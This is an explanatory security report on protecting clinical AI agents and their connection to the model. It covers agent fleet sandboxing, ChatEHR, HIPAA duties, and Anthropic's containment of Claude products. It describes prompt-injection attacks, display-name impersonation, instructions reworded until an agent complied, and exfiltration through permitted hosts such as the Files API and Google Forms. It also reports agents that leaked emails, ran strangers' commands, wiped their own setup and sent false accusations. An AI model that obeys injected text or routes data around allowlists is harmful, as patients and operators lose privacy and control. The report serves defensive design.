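Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, and did not estimate how often they do. They also let untrusted people into the agents' chat channels, against OpenClaw's security advice. The agents in these three cases ran on the open model Kimi K2.5, whereas Maiti's fleet uses Claude. However, two Claude agents in the same study ran shell commands for strangers, so changing the model would not remove the problem. The study still can't be used to predict the failure rate of the company's fleet.

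### The four layers and their overhead

The first layer runs each agent under gVisor, which uses a second kernel to handle the agent's system calls. Maiti reports that this adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection, at most 1% of the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model takes to respond. Sequential file reads have a larger overhead of 20 to 40%, which Maiti considers unimportant because the agents spend their time waiting for the model.

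The same would be true of the hospital agent in the potassium example, which reads one small file of laboratory values. The slowdown could be noticeable for an agent that scans years of records for a research question, since a ten-minute read would take 12 to 14 minutes. Maiti does not describe the benchmark, the hardware or the number of runs, so these figures are only a rough guide. Podala Narasimha says gVisor's overhead falls mainly on workloads that make many system calls. Opening thousands of small files would be such a workload, and Maiti's two figures don't cover it.

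The second layer is a credential proxy in a sidecar, a separate container that runs beside the agent. The sidecar adds keys to the agent's requests and can limit their frequency, destination and size. The third layer is a network allowlist for each type of agent.

The fourth layer labels text. OpenClaw wraps each incoming message in an envelope that records the sender, channel and time, and instructs the model to trust only the envelope about identity. The framework marks display names, quoted messages, chat history and tool output as untrusted. Five written rules reinforce the labels, including one against treating quoted text as commands and another to ask the user when in doubt.

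Maiti calls this the most brittle layer because it works only if the model follows the instructions. Maiti reports that labelling made the agents less likely to obey injected text in tests, but gives no figures. Maiti also describes the envelope as "cryptographically structured" without mentioning a signature or a key. The envelope could still help without either. When a researcher in *Agents of Chaos* copied the owner's display name in a channel the agent already knew, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID number was wrong and refused. The trick worked only in a new channel, where the agent relied on the display name. An envelope that always included the ID would give the model the evidence it needs to detect the impostor, but the model would still have to use it.

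None of the layers deals directly with database access, one of the four critical risks. Maiti writes that agents need row-level security, column restrictions and query auditing to prevent unrestricted access to patient data, but the architecture includes none of these. Without them, agents could fetch identifiers they don't need, as Lee and colleagues' agents did.

### What was running in March 2026

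In the abstract, Maiti presents an architecture "developed and deployed" for the nine agents. In the section on machine images, however, Maiti calls the four-layer system on Kubernetes "the current migration target." Kubernetes is software that runs containers across many machines. Until the migration, the agents remained on ordinary virtual machines, which the company had hardened in stages. Maiti's comparison of the stages shows how far the latest one was from the plan:

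| Control | Machine image of 9 March 2026 | Planned Kubernetes system |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Multi-user setup | gVisor |
| Credentials | Files that only their owner can read | Credential proxy |
| Outgoing traffic | DNS filtering | Allowlist for each agent |
| Hostile text | Written rules | Rules, envelopes and labels |
| Drift detection | None | Automated audit |

By Maiti's account, the first three layers belonged to the future system and only the written rules from the fourth were in place, although an automated audit did run on the old machines on 11 March. The allowlists also suggest that the controls were not yet in use. They include Anthropic's own address for model requests, but the fleet reaches Claude through Bedrock. Agents confined to those lists would lose access to Claude, so the company had probably not applied the lists to the running fleet.

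The dates also don't support Maiti's claim of a 90-day record. The company built the first machine image on 3 February, the second on 16 February and the third on 9 March, a span of 34 days. Ninety days from the first image would end on 4 May, but the paper is dated March 2026. The fleet may have started earlier, but the paper contains no dated measurements from before February.

Security did improve over those 34 days. The first image had no firewall. The second added one, along with protection against password guessing and tighter permissions on files that hold keys. The third added logging of outgoing connections and filtering of DNS lookups, which can stop an agent from finding a blocked site by name. A program that already has the site's IP address doesn't need a lookup, so DNS filtering is much weaker than an allowlist that refuses connections to any destination not on it.

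The audit shows why the company wanted a credential proxy. It produced four high-severity findings on three of the nine machines:

- One machine's `.bashrc`, a file of commands that run when a shell starts, exported 12 credentials, including a GitHub token and Bedrock keys. Programs launched from that shell would inherit them.
- A second machine's `.bashrc` exported a Bedrock key.
- On two machines, any user account could read the file that stored all the agent's credentials. These count as two findings.

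The company fixed all four the same day. Four medium-severity findings, all about environment files in the agents' workspaces, stayed open. The other six machines had nothing above low severity. The second image had tightened the permissions on credential files almost a month earlier, so either some machines had missed the changes or later work had undone them. A proxy avoids this kind of drift because the agent never receives a key that it could leave in a start-up file.

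During the repairs, the company removed the exported keys and backed up the files, but Maiti doesn't mention replacing the keys. If the company didn't replace them, anyone who had already copied one could still use it, and the backups may also contain them. An operator that finds an exposed key should revoke it, issue a new one and then delete the old copies.

The audit counted misplaced keys and loose permissions. Maiti reports no experiment that attacks the agents before and after the controls were added to compare how much data leaks. Podala Narasimha outlines such an experiment. Testers would pair ordinary tasks with injected ones and run them with no controls, with each layer alone, and with all layers together. They would also switch off the upper layers to see whether a lower one still blocks the harm. The components that Maiti says are open source include a synthetic test fleet. It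 could be used for this experiment, but Maiti gives no results from it and no download address.

### Addresses, names and accounts

The planned allowlists contain domain names such as `api.github.com`, and Maiti says that Kubernetes network policies will enforce them. According to the Kubernetes documentation, standard policies control traffic by IP address and port, so they can't enforce these lists directly. To permit GitHub, an operator would have to look up and enter its current IP addresses.

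That list soon goes out of date, because large services spread their traffic over many addresses and change them often. An outdated list can block legitimate requests, or permit an address that another customer of the same hosting company now uses. Maiti acknowledges the problem and suggests either updating the list regularly or using a DNS-aware controller.

Cilium, a widely used networking system for Kubernetes, takes the second approach. The operator writes a rule that permits a domain name. According to Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies*, the software sends DNS lookups through its own proxy, learns which addresses belong to the permitted name, and respects the expiry time on each answer. The operator doesn't have to keep a list of addresses, but the software still converts names to addresses, so these rules have the same limitations as address rules. If two services share an address, a rule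 that permits the first may also allow traffic to the second.

The DNS proxy needs its own rule, which is easy to get wrong. In Podala Narasimha's example policy, the agent can connect to only one outside host but can look up any name. Since the name in a lookup can carry data, this leaves a small gap in the egress control. The operator can close it by limiting lookups to the names the agent is allowed to reach.

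Cloud providers set limits on rules that filter by domain name, though a short allowlist should rarely reach them. Google Cloud lets one policy resolve to at most 50 IP addresses, according to its *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies*. Podala Narasimha writes that on Microsoft's Azure the feature is a paid add-on and may slow down above about 1,000 requests per second from a single pod, the small group of containers that Kubernetes runs as a unit.

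Maiti also writes that the network policies will log every blocked connection. Kubernetes' *Clarify the 3 primitives used for defining policy targets*, an older revision of the project's documentation, lists such logging among the things that standard policies cannot do. The company would need additional network software to get these logs. Without them, it could miss repeated blocked connections, which often show that someone is trying to steer an agent.

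Even a rule that matches hostnames perfectly doesn't control which account receives the data. Maiti's research and development agents may reach Anthropic, GitHub and the project tracker Linear. The operations agents may reach Anthropic, Slack and Telegram. Outsiders also hold accounts on GitHub, Slack and Telegram. If hostile text took over an operations agent, the agent could send data to a stranger's Telegram chat, and the network rule would allow it because Telegram is a permitted host. The worked example in Cilium's *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies* permits `api.github.com` and blocks `support.github.com`, but it also treats every GitHub account alike.

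The sidecar reads each request and adds the company's own key, but it shares a pod with the agent. Containers in a pod share network resources, according to Google Cloud's *Learn GKE networking architecture*, so a pod-level rule that lets the sidecar reach GitHub also lets the agent reach GitHub directly. The agent wouldn't have the company's key on that route, but it could use someone else's. The request would then bypass the sidecar's limits on size and destination.

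To fix this, the company could move the proxy to a separate pod and let the agent connect only to that. Podala Narasimha designs the agent's network this way. The agent can reach DNS, a gateway and the model, while tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials and carry out the agent's actions. The gateway also checks the actions the agent requests, and allows pull requests (proposed code changes) only to approved repositories. Google Cloud's *Best Practices for using Cloud Service Mesh egress gateways on GKE clusters* describes a similar arrangement for general web traffic, with proxies on dedicated machines and rules that can inspect the content of requests.

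A gateway would keep an agent from reaching strangers' accounts if it discarded any key the agent supplied, added the company's own, and permitted only named repositories and channels. The company would still have to check who can see those repositories and channels, because a public repository or a Slack channel with outside members would expose the data just as much.

### Recounting the eleven attacks

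Maiti claims in the abstract that the architecture covers all eleven attack patterns in *Agents of Chaos*, but the table that matches attacks to layers lists a layer for only nine. The other two are censorship by the model's provider, which Maiti considers out of scope, and a case of two agents helping each other to download research papers, which isn't an attack. Of the nine, Maiti concedes that the written rules only partly address one, in which a researcher made an agent feel obliged to accept ever larger demands. That leaves eight patterns with a full defence on paper. In the text, Maiti counts nine full defences, one partial defence and one case out of scope, but there are nine full defences only if the helpful agents count as an attack that the architecture stops.

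Some of the eight look doubtful given the details of the original cases. Maiti relies on gVisor to limit the damage in several of them, but Shapira and colleagues had already put each agent in its own virtual machine, which is at least as strong a boundary. In one case, an agent wiped its own email setup to protect a stranger's secret. A sandbox would not prevent that, because the agent damaged only what it was allowed to change.

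The two cases most like a leak of patient records are the 124 emails and the email with the social security number. (Maiti's table lists the 124 emails under the wrong case.) In both, the agent disclosed the data through its usual chat channel, which a network allowlist has to permit for the agent to do its job. Neither a sandbox nor a credential proxy would stop the agent from posting a reply, so the only protections in these cases are the text labels and written rules.

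Two more cases depend on the fourth layer alone. One is the copied display name. In the other, an agent followed a shared document that a researcher later filled with harmful instructions. The allowlist would not have blocked the document because it was on GitHub, which the research and development agents are allowed to reach. The agent refused about half the time, and the researcher reworded the instructions until it complied.

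The infrastructure layers work better against other failures. Limits on memory and processor time would contain the agents that started endless background tasks. Blocking email servers would have stopped the agent that sent a false accusation to its whole contact list, though an operations agent could still post the same message on Slack or Telegram.

A stronger defence against the two email leaks would check who is asking before any tool runs. Podala Narasimha proposes giving each tool call a token that identifies both the agent and the user, and allowing only actions that both are permitted to take. A stranger with no right to the mailbox would get nothing from it, however urgent the request sounded. For the hospital agent, the chart tool would apply the same check using the clinician's existing access rights, and the model could not override the result.

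### An auditor with access to every machine

The company's audit agent, Tony, is also an OpenClaw agent. Tony logs in to all nine machines over SSH, the standard protocol for remote control, and searches them for exposed keys, loose permissions and differences in configuration. It can also make repairs. Maiti recognises that this access makes Tony the most valuable target in the fleet, since anyone who controls it can reach every other agent's machine.

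The job also exposes Tony to text from outsiders. Tony reads command histories and workspace files, where another agent may have saved part of a hostile message. An attacker who can influence only a minor agent could therefore try to reach Tony, the most powerful agent, through a file it is bound to inspect. Some of these files also contain live keys, which may enter the conversation that the framework sends to the model.

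Maiti restricts Tony in three ways. Tony's cloud account has permissions only for fleet management and audit-log settings, only its own user account can read its credentials, and Google's Admin Activity logs record its actions where it can't alter them. These logs cover administrative changes to cloud resources, such as a new permission, but not which files someone reads after logging in to a machine. To find out whether Tony had opened a file it shouldn't have, the company would need separate session logs, stored where Tony can't access them.

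A tight network allowlist wouldn't contain Tony either, because Tony can run commands on the fleet's other machines and use their network access. The planned list limits audit agents to those machines, Anthropic and a Google Cloud service that supplies information about the machine an agent runs on. Tony could still reach Telegram through any operations agent's machine that has access to it.

For future work, Maiti suggests replacing the agent with ordinary scanners or separating the part that finds problems from the part that fixes them. The March findings support using a scanner, since a short script can check whether a file is readable by everyone or whether a start-up file exports something that looks like a key, and it won't follow instructions in the files. It could report the file and the type of problem without copying the key. A separate program, allowed to make only a few specific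 repairs, could then correct file modes and remove exports, while a person handles anything unusual.

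## Stanford's ChatEHR and the connection to the model

An agent sends what it reads to its model. Unless the hospital runs that model itself, patient data leaves the hospital whenever the agent reads it, even without an attack or a mistake.

For the potassium question, suppose the chart tool returns 10,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). The agent then searches PubMed, fetches an abstract and runs its program twice. The runtime resends the conversation after each of these five results, so it sends the chart text five times, or 50,000 tokens in all. Some services avoid this by storing the conversation, but then the provider keeps a copy.

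An egress proxy can't block requests to the model without stopping the agent, and it can't strip out the clinical details because the model needs them. The hospital can still choose who runs the model, agree terms with that company and limit how much of the chart goes into each request. Stanford Health Care has published details of how it handled this for ChatEHR, a chat window where clinicians ask questions about a patient's record.

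### From the chart to the model

Stanford began in January 2024 with SecureGPT, a web application approved for patient data that now offers 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff had to copy and paste chart text into SecureGPT, which discouraged them from using it for long records. ChatEHR fetches chart text itself.

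A clinician opens ChatEHR inside Epic, the hospital's records system, and chooses which types of data to load and from what period. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) describes what happens next. ChatEHR takes the clinician's credentials and the current patient from Epic, and a data service retrieves the live record through FHIR. An early version used a reporting database that updated only once a night. A router then picks a model. If the record is too long for one request, the platform splits it and sends the parts in parallel. All requests pass through a Stanford-hosted gateway that handles authorization, logging and monitoring for every model provider.

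ChatEHR's chat window is simpler than the hospital agent. The clinician and the software decide what the model reads, and the model only answers. Neither account mentions a web search or code tool, so hostile text in a record could distort an answer but would have no obvious way to send data out. The chat window should still block remote images, which could carry data out as they did in Kearns's experiment. This precaution matters because more than half of sessions include records from other institutions, which Stanford's staff didn't write.

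The connection to the model carries far more data than a PubMed search. Shah and colleagues report that ChatEHR processed over 19 billion tokens in roughly its first three months. They give 23,000 sessions for that period in one place, and 16,427 conversations with 23,633 responses in another, so the first figure probably counts responses. On that reading:

19 billion tokens ÷ 23,633 responses ≈ 800,000 tokens per response

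At about four characters per token, that is 3.2 megabytes, roughly 2,000 times the 1,500 bytes that fit in a long search URL. Very large records raise the average, and about a third of queries used fewer than 120,000 tokens.

### Users, logs and errors

In September 2025, Stanford opened the chat window to its physicians and advanced practice providers, who number about 7,000. Users first watch a training video that tells them to check the model's output before relying on it. By the time of the paper, 1,075 people had completed the training, and about 100 used ChatEHR each day. Stanford also runs seven automations, which apply fixed prompts to many patients' records to find, for example, surgical infections or patients who could move to a lower-acuity unit.

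The session logs record the data sources, the time range, each question and answer, and any rating the user gave. Stanford uses the logs to find common tasks and estimate error rates. Because the questions and answers contain patient data, the logs need the same protection as the chart. Stanford HAI says researchers study anonymized versions.

Shah and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each passage of 719 summaries with excerpts retrieved from the patient's record. The summaries had an average of 2.33 unsupported claims each, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half the summaries had no more than one. Gemini could have marked a true statement as unsupported if the search missed the relevant excerpt. Stanford plans to add links from each fact to its source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026)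 describes a similar system, Duke's Scout, which already has these links.

The published benefits are less certain than the usage figures. Stanford estimates that the chat window saves $2.2 million of staff time a year, assuming each query saves ten minutes. Stanford HAI also claims that responses take less than a second, but Shah and colleagues report that most answers took up to 20 seconds and those from larger records up to 50.

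### Where the model runs

A hospital can keep the model call inside its own network by running the model on its own hardware. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a Belgian university hospital that runs its assistant this way, using the open model Qwen3-235B. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened the assistant to all staff, and 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it over five months. Local hosting is therefore practical for a whole hospital, at least for finding information and drafting notes.

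*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) found that several local models could answer questions about patients accurately, but with some clinically significant errors. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, warn that someone can plant hidden behaviour in an open model without lowering its benchmark scores, and that later safety training may not remove it. The hospital therefore needs to check where its copy came from. It also needs an egress proxy, because a local model with a web tool can leak data as easily as a remote one.

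The second option is a private cloud deployment, in which the hospital rents computing from a cloud company under a contract that covers patient data. Stanford runs its SecureGPT gateway in what Shah and colleagues call its "secure cloud infrastructure," but it pays for model use by the request, which suggests that other companies run at least some of the models. Stanford HAI says that connecting outside AI tools through the platform will ensure that identifiable data "never leaves the enterprise." For tools that use the same models, this is true only if the enterprise includes rented cloud services.

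The third option is a general commercial service such as ChatGPT or OpenAI's programming interface (API), where the privacy terms depend on the product. According to OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), customers may send PHI through the API only with special retention settings. Under the strictest setting, zero data retention, OpenAI doesn't save the content to disk or log it for human review, though some functions still have to store data. ChatGPT Enterprise keeps conversations for the length of the contract unless a user deletes them or the customer sets a shorter period. Personal accounts and ChatGPT Business aren't eligible for PHI at all, so a clinician who pastes a chart into one sends it to OpenAI without a HIPAA contract covering that use.

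| Arrangement | What leaves the hospital | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital hardware | Nothing through the model call | The hospital's own administrators |
| Private cloud under contract | Record text in each request | The hospital's administrators and, within the contract's limits, the cloud or model company |
| General commercial service | Record text, plus anything that search, apps or code send onward | The vendor, within its terms, and any third party those features contact |

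OpenAI also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, which has audit logs and lets customers manage their own encryption keys. OpenAI says its HIPAA contract for this product covers only a list of eligible functions, which excludes improved memory. The product can also connect to Epic. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, the connection is read-only and follows each clinician's existing chart permissions. These limits protect the chart from changes and unauthorized readers, but they don't control where the text goes after ChatGPT has read it.

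### Removing identifiers before the call

A hospital can also remove identifiers before it sends the text. HIPAA no longer treats data as PHI once the hospital has de-identified it by one of two methods. Under the first, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, most places smaller than a state and all dates more precise than a year, and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify the patient. Under the second, a qualified expert determines that the risk of identification is very small.

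The first method would make the potassium question unanswerable, because the agent can't tell whether the level has risen since the patient started the drug if every date is just "2026." Software could replace the dates with the number of days since the first dose, which would preserve the trend. Free text is harder to clean. A filter that treats "Addison" as a surname could delete a diagnosis of Addison's disease, which can itself raise potassium. A filter that deletes less might keep the diagnosis but miss the name of the patient's daughter in a nurse's note.

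Removing identifiers could also make some existing errors worse. Shah and colleagues reviewed ChatEHR's mistakes by hand during the pilot and found that many concerned the order of events or who had done what. With altered dates and missing staff names, the model would have less information to get these right.

Even a record with no names can identify someone. Suppose a hospital serves 500,000 people and a patient has a condition that affects one person in 50,000. If half the people with the condition are women and a tenth are in their forties, the expected number of matches is:

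500,000 × 1/50,000 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 0.5

A woman in her forties with this condition is therefore probably the only one in the area. The model provider can guess the area because it knows which hospital's account sent the request. It would still need another source, such as a news story or a patient forum, to find her name.

A more practical approach for treatment is to have the chart tool replace the name and record number with placeholders, then restore them when the answer comes back. The hospital keeps the key that links the placeholders to the patient. The text will often still count as PHI, so the hospital needs a contract with the model provider. But the model never receives the name in those fields, so it can't put it into a web search. Neither account of ChatEHR describes this step.

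### US law in December 2026

HIPAA's Security Rule sets three requirements that bear directly on an agent and its connection to the model:

- **Access:** only people and software programs with access rights may reach electronic PHI, and each user needs a unique identifier.
- **Audit:** the hospital must record and examine activity in systems that contain or use electronic PHI.
- **Transmission:** the hospital must guard against unauthorized access to PHI while it travels over a network. It must encrypt the data if that is reasonable and appropriate, and otherwise document why not and use a reasonable alternative if one exists.

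ChatEHR uses the clinician's own credentials, which helps with the first requirement, and its central logs help with the second. Encryption helps with the third by protecting data in transit, but it doesn't stop an agent from sending a record to the wrong website.

In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed stricter security rules that would make encryption mandatory, with limited exceptions. The rules are not in force, and Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026) reports that HHS has put off the final version until July 2027. The EHR Association, an industry group, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that the proposal requires encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any.

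The minimum necessary standard comes from a separate part of HIPAA, the Privacy Rule. It doesn't apply when a hospital discloses PHI to a health care provider for treatment, or when a provider requests PHI for that purpose. A hospital must still decide which kinds of data each role on its own staff needs, though it may decide that treating physicians need the whole chart. A model company isn't a health care provider, so a hospital shouldn't assume that the treatment exception covers everything it sends to the company.

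Clinicians can use ChatEHR's menu of data types and dates to narrow what they send, but a third of sessions loaded every available type. Loading everything may be justified for a complicated patient, but it is harder to justify for a question about one laboratory value. Lee and colleagues' experiment suggests that unneeded data may not improve the answer. Automations need extra care because some of their tasks, such as tracking surgical infections across the hospital, are normally health care operations, not treatment.

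A company that handles PHI on a hospital's behalf is a business associate, and the hospital must have a business associate agreement with it. The agreement limits how the company may use the data and requires it to protect the data and report breaches. HHS published changes to the Privacy Rule in November 2026, mostly about patients' access to their records and care coordination. According to *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (Hellman, 2026), hospitals have until July 19, 2027 to comply, and some existing agreements can stay in place until January 2028.

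### When the agent posts a record to a third site

Suppose the hospital has a business associate agreement with OpenAI and uses its API. While answering the potassium question, the agent posts the patient's name and laboratory values to a public charting website to get a clearer graph, but the hospital has no agreement with that website.

The agreement covers the record text that the hospital sent to OpenAI. But OpenAI's model only proposed the upload, and the hospital's own runtime carried it out. Under the November 2024 version of OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum*, the company's duties apply only to PHI it receives from the customer. OpenAI promises to report its own impermissible disclosures, but the hospital made this one. The hospital also agrees in the addendum that everything it sends is the minimum OpenAI needs, so it is responsible for trimming the record.

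The hospital's egress proxy could have blocked this upload because the code ran in the hospital's sandbox, but it may not be able to block an upload that starts inside a vendor's product. ChatGPT Enterprise can search the web, connect to other companies' apps and run code that makes network requests, and some of that traffic never passes through the hospital's network. In its guide, OpenAI warns that these features can send data to third parties that don't offer HIPAA-compliant services. It recommends switching them off and makes the customer "solely liable" for any HIPAA breach that results from leaving them on. If a hospital signs the agreement but never changes the settings, its agent may still be able to send records elsewhere, even though the contract covers the model.

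After the upload, the hospital must presume a breach unless it can show a low probability that the data was compromised. It must consider what the data contained, who received it, whether anyone viewed it and how far the hospital has reduced the risk, for example by getting the website to delete the file. If it can't show a low probability, it must notify the patient without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. It must also notify HHS, within the same 60 days if the breach affects 500 or more people, or in a yearly report if it affects fewer.

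The proxy's log will be important evidence. If it lists only the destination and time, the hospital will know that the agent contacted the charting website but not whether it sent one potassium value or the whole chart. A log of the full request would show what the agent sent.

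## Claude's approved destinations and the upload they permitted

A hospital's proxy can stop an upload to a charting website by refusing any host that isn't on its approved list. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that Claude could send a user's documents to a stranger through an Anthropic host, which the proxy had to permit because the agent couldn't work without it. In May 2026, Anthropic described the flaw and its fix in an account of how it contains its three main agent products. The products differ in where the agent's code runs and how much they rely on the user to spot danger.

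### Where the code runs

The chat service claude.ai runs code on Anthropic's own servers, in a gVisor container that lasts for one session. The code can't reach the user's computer, so Anthropic's main task is to protect its own systems and keep each customer's data separate. The isolation also means that the agent can't use the user's local files or keep a workspace between sessions.

Claude Code needs those files, along with a shell and the network, so it runs on the programmer's computer. At first it could read freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or went online. Anthropic considered this workable because programmers can usually understand the commands they approve. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the approval prompts. Anthropic then used the operating system's own features to build a sandbox that lets the agent write inside the project folder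 and denies network access by default. In the company's internal use, the sandbox cut prompts by 84%.

Cowork does general office work on the user's computer, and its typical user can't be expected to judge a shell command. Anthropic therefore chose a boundary that doesn't depend on the user's approval. Cowork's code runs in a virtual machine that can access only the folder the user selects and Claude's own settings folder. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. Folders can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete.

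The whole agent originally ran inside the virtual machine, so any start-up failure left Cowork unable to respond. Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model onto the host, but kept the code the model writes inside the virtual machine. It also moved local connectors, the small programs that link Claude to other software, onto the host, partly because some of them need a database or another process there. A hospital that installs such a connector should treat it as ordinary software with access to the computer, because the virtual machine no longer confines it.

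Most clinicians are more like Cowork's users than Claude Code's, so the hospital agent also needs a boundary that doesn't depend on them. A virtual machine provides one, but the hospital's security software can't monitor the agent inside it from the host. Anthropic offers event logs instead, which it concedes are not the same as live monitoring.

### What approval prompts catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, up from the earlier 93%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. In a more direct test from the same article, researchers gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

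Real users may be more careful than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and wouldn't have been harmed by a careless click. But a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably turned down for their quality rather than their safety. Still, a hospital would do better to ask a clinician once whether the agent may search outside literature for this patient than to ask about every connection.

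Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether each action may run. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Hostile text in a file therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent can't use its explanations to get an action approved.

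In tests, an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless real actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

Consent was also the problem in the February phishing exercise. The deceived employee had launched Claude with the malicious prompt, so checking Claude's actions against the user's wishes would not have flagged the theft. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment could have stopped it, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach. By August, Anthropic had also designed the classifier never to approve sending secrets to an outside destination, whatever the user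 asked. That rule helps only when the classifier recognizes both the secrets and the outside destination.

After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in Slack, then realized that some of the company's own agents read Slack. They added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. A hospital investigating a hostile referral letter has the same problem, and should keep copies out of the charts and shared folders that its agents read.

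### An upload to someone else's account

Cowork's virtual machine was meant to contain an attack even if the user didn't notice it. The flaw that got past it first appeared in claude.ai, and the security researcher Johann Rehberger described it in October 2025 in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. By default, claude.ai's code tool could connect to a short list of hosts, mostly for installing software, but also including Anthropic's API. Part of that API, the Files API, stores uploaded files in the account that the request's key belongs to. A malicious document could supply an attacker's key and get Claude to upload the user's data with it. The proxy allowed the upload because it was addressed to Anthropic, and did not check whose account would receive the file.

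A single upload could hold 30 megabytes. The longest PubMed search in the earlier example carries 1,500 bytes, so one upload is worth:

30,000,000 ÷ 1,500 = 20,000 searches

At NCBI's ordinary limit of three requests per second, an agent would need almost two hours to send that much through searches.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour, calling it a model safety issue outside the scope of its vulnerability programme. Five days later, it said this had been a mistake and such reports were in scope. The flaw remained in January 2026, when the security company PromptArmor demonstrated it in Cowork two days after the product's release. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, hidden text in a document caused Cowork to upload a loan file containing partial social security numbers. Cowork never asked the user for approval. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small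 model, but Opus 4.5, which resists injected instructions better, also sent out customer records in a separate test.

Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding another proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. This proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine for the session, so it rejects an outsider's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch a web address on the agent's behalf. Cowork's allowlist wouldn't apply to such a fetch because it would come from Anthropic's network.

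The check has to happen on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Rehberger had proposed much the same fix in October, suggesting that the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic describes the fix only for Cowork and doesn't say whether claude.ai received an equivalent one.

A hospital can add a second check on its own network. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes a header, added to every request by the hospital's proxy, that lists the organizations whose accounts may be used. Anthropic refuses logins and keys from any other organization. The proxy needs TLS inspection to add the header, and it must overwrite any copy already in the request, or a program could supply its own list. This check would still work if hostile code disabled the proxy inside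 the virtual machine, but it accepts any key from the hospital's organization, not just the one for the current session. OpenAI's *Corporate network controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes a similar header for blocking other ChatGPT workspaces.

Disabling uploads in the hospital's own account would not have blocked this upload, because it used an outsider's API key. Anthropic already makes the Files API unavailable to customers who use its API under a HIPAA agreement, but that restriction on the hospital's account does not carry over to the outsider's. The hospital still needs a proxy that rejects the outsider's key.

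### A permitted domain is a set of permitted functions

Anthropic now describes each entry on its allowlist as a grant of capabilities, because allowing a domain lets a program use every function it can reach there. It previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations.

An outsider can receive data through a permitted host only if the host can store or forward what the agent sends and the outsider can read it where it ends up. A domain rule controls neither condition. The hospital can close the gap by restricting which operations the agent may use, or which accounts and locations may receive the data.

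Limiting an agent to read requests does not always stop it from sending data out, because some services accept data through those requests. According to PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), a program can submit answers to a Google Form just by opening a web address that contains them. A hospital that allows Google Docs so that its agent can read a shared protocol therefore also allows the agent to send data to a stranger's form.

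Wildcards cause a similar problem with cloud storage. If the hospital permits every address under `amazonaws.com` so that it can reach its own storage bucket, it also permits other customers' buckets. Claude Science, Anthropic's application for researchers, always blocks storage addresses that put the bucket's name after the host name, where a domain filter can't see it. Anthropic's *Network requirements* explains that users may permit a bucket whose name is part of the host name, since the filter can then tell one bucket from another.

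The table applies the rule to destinations that a hospital might consider for its agent.

| Destination | Could an outsider read what the agent sends? | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| Literature search (PubMed) | NCBI could. An attacker would need access to NCBI's traffic or logs. | Permit only search and retrieval on NCBI's one interface host, or search a local copy. |
| Code repository (GitHub) | Yes, through a public repository or one the outsider controls. | Permit downloads only. If the agent must write, permit named private repositories with the hospital's credential. |
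| Package registry (npm, PyPI) | Yes, if the agent publishes a package there. | Permit downloads only, or use an internal mirror. |
| Messaging (Slack, Telegram) | Yes, in a channel or chat the outsider belongs to. | Send through a gateway that adds the hospital's credential and permits only named internal channels. |
| Model service (Anthropic) | Yes, if the service accepts the outsider's key. | Accept only the session's own token, and restrict the organization at the hospital's proxy. |

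The potassium question doesn't require a package registry if the hospital installs the Python libraries in the sandbox beforehand.

A research team that analyses data all day may need new packages more often. A mirror, the hospital's own copy of a registry, lets the team install them without giving the agent a public place to publish. The hospital can also vet packages before the agent runs them. In July 2026, each Claude Science user managed their own list of permitted domains, and Anthropic offered no central control. By November, an organization could set the list for everyone and replace the main Python registries with a mirror. When Claude Science builds an environment, its traffic to the mirror bypasses the outbound proxy, so the hospital would have to log that traffic at the mirror.

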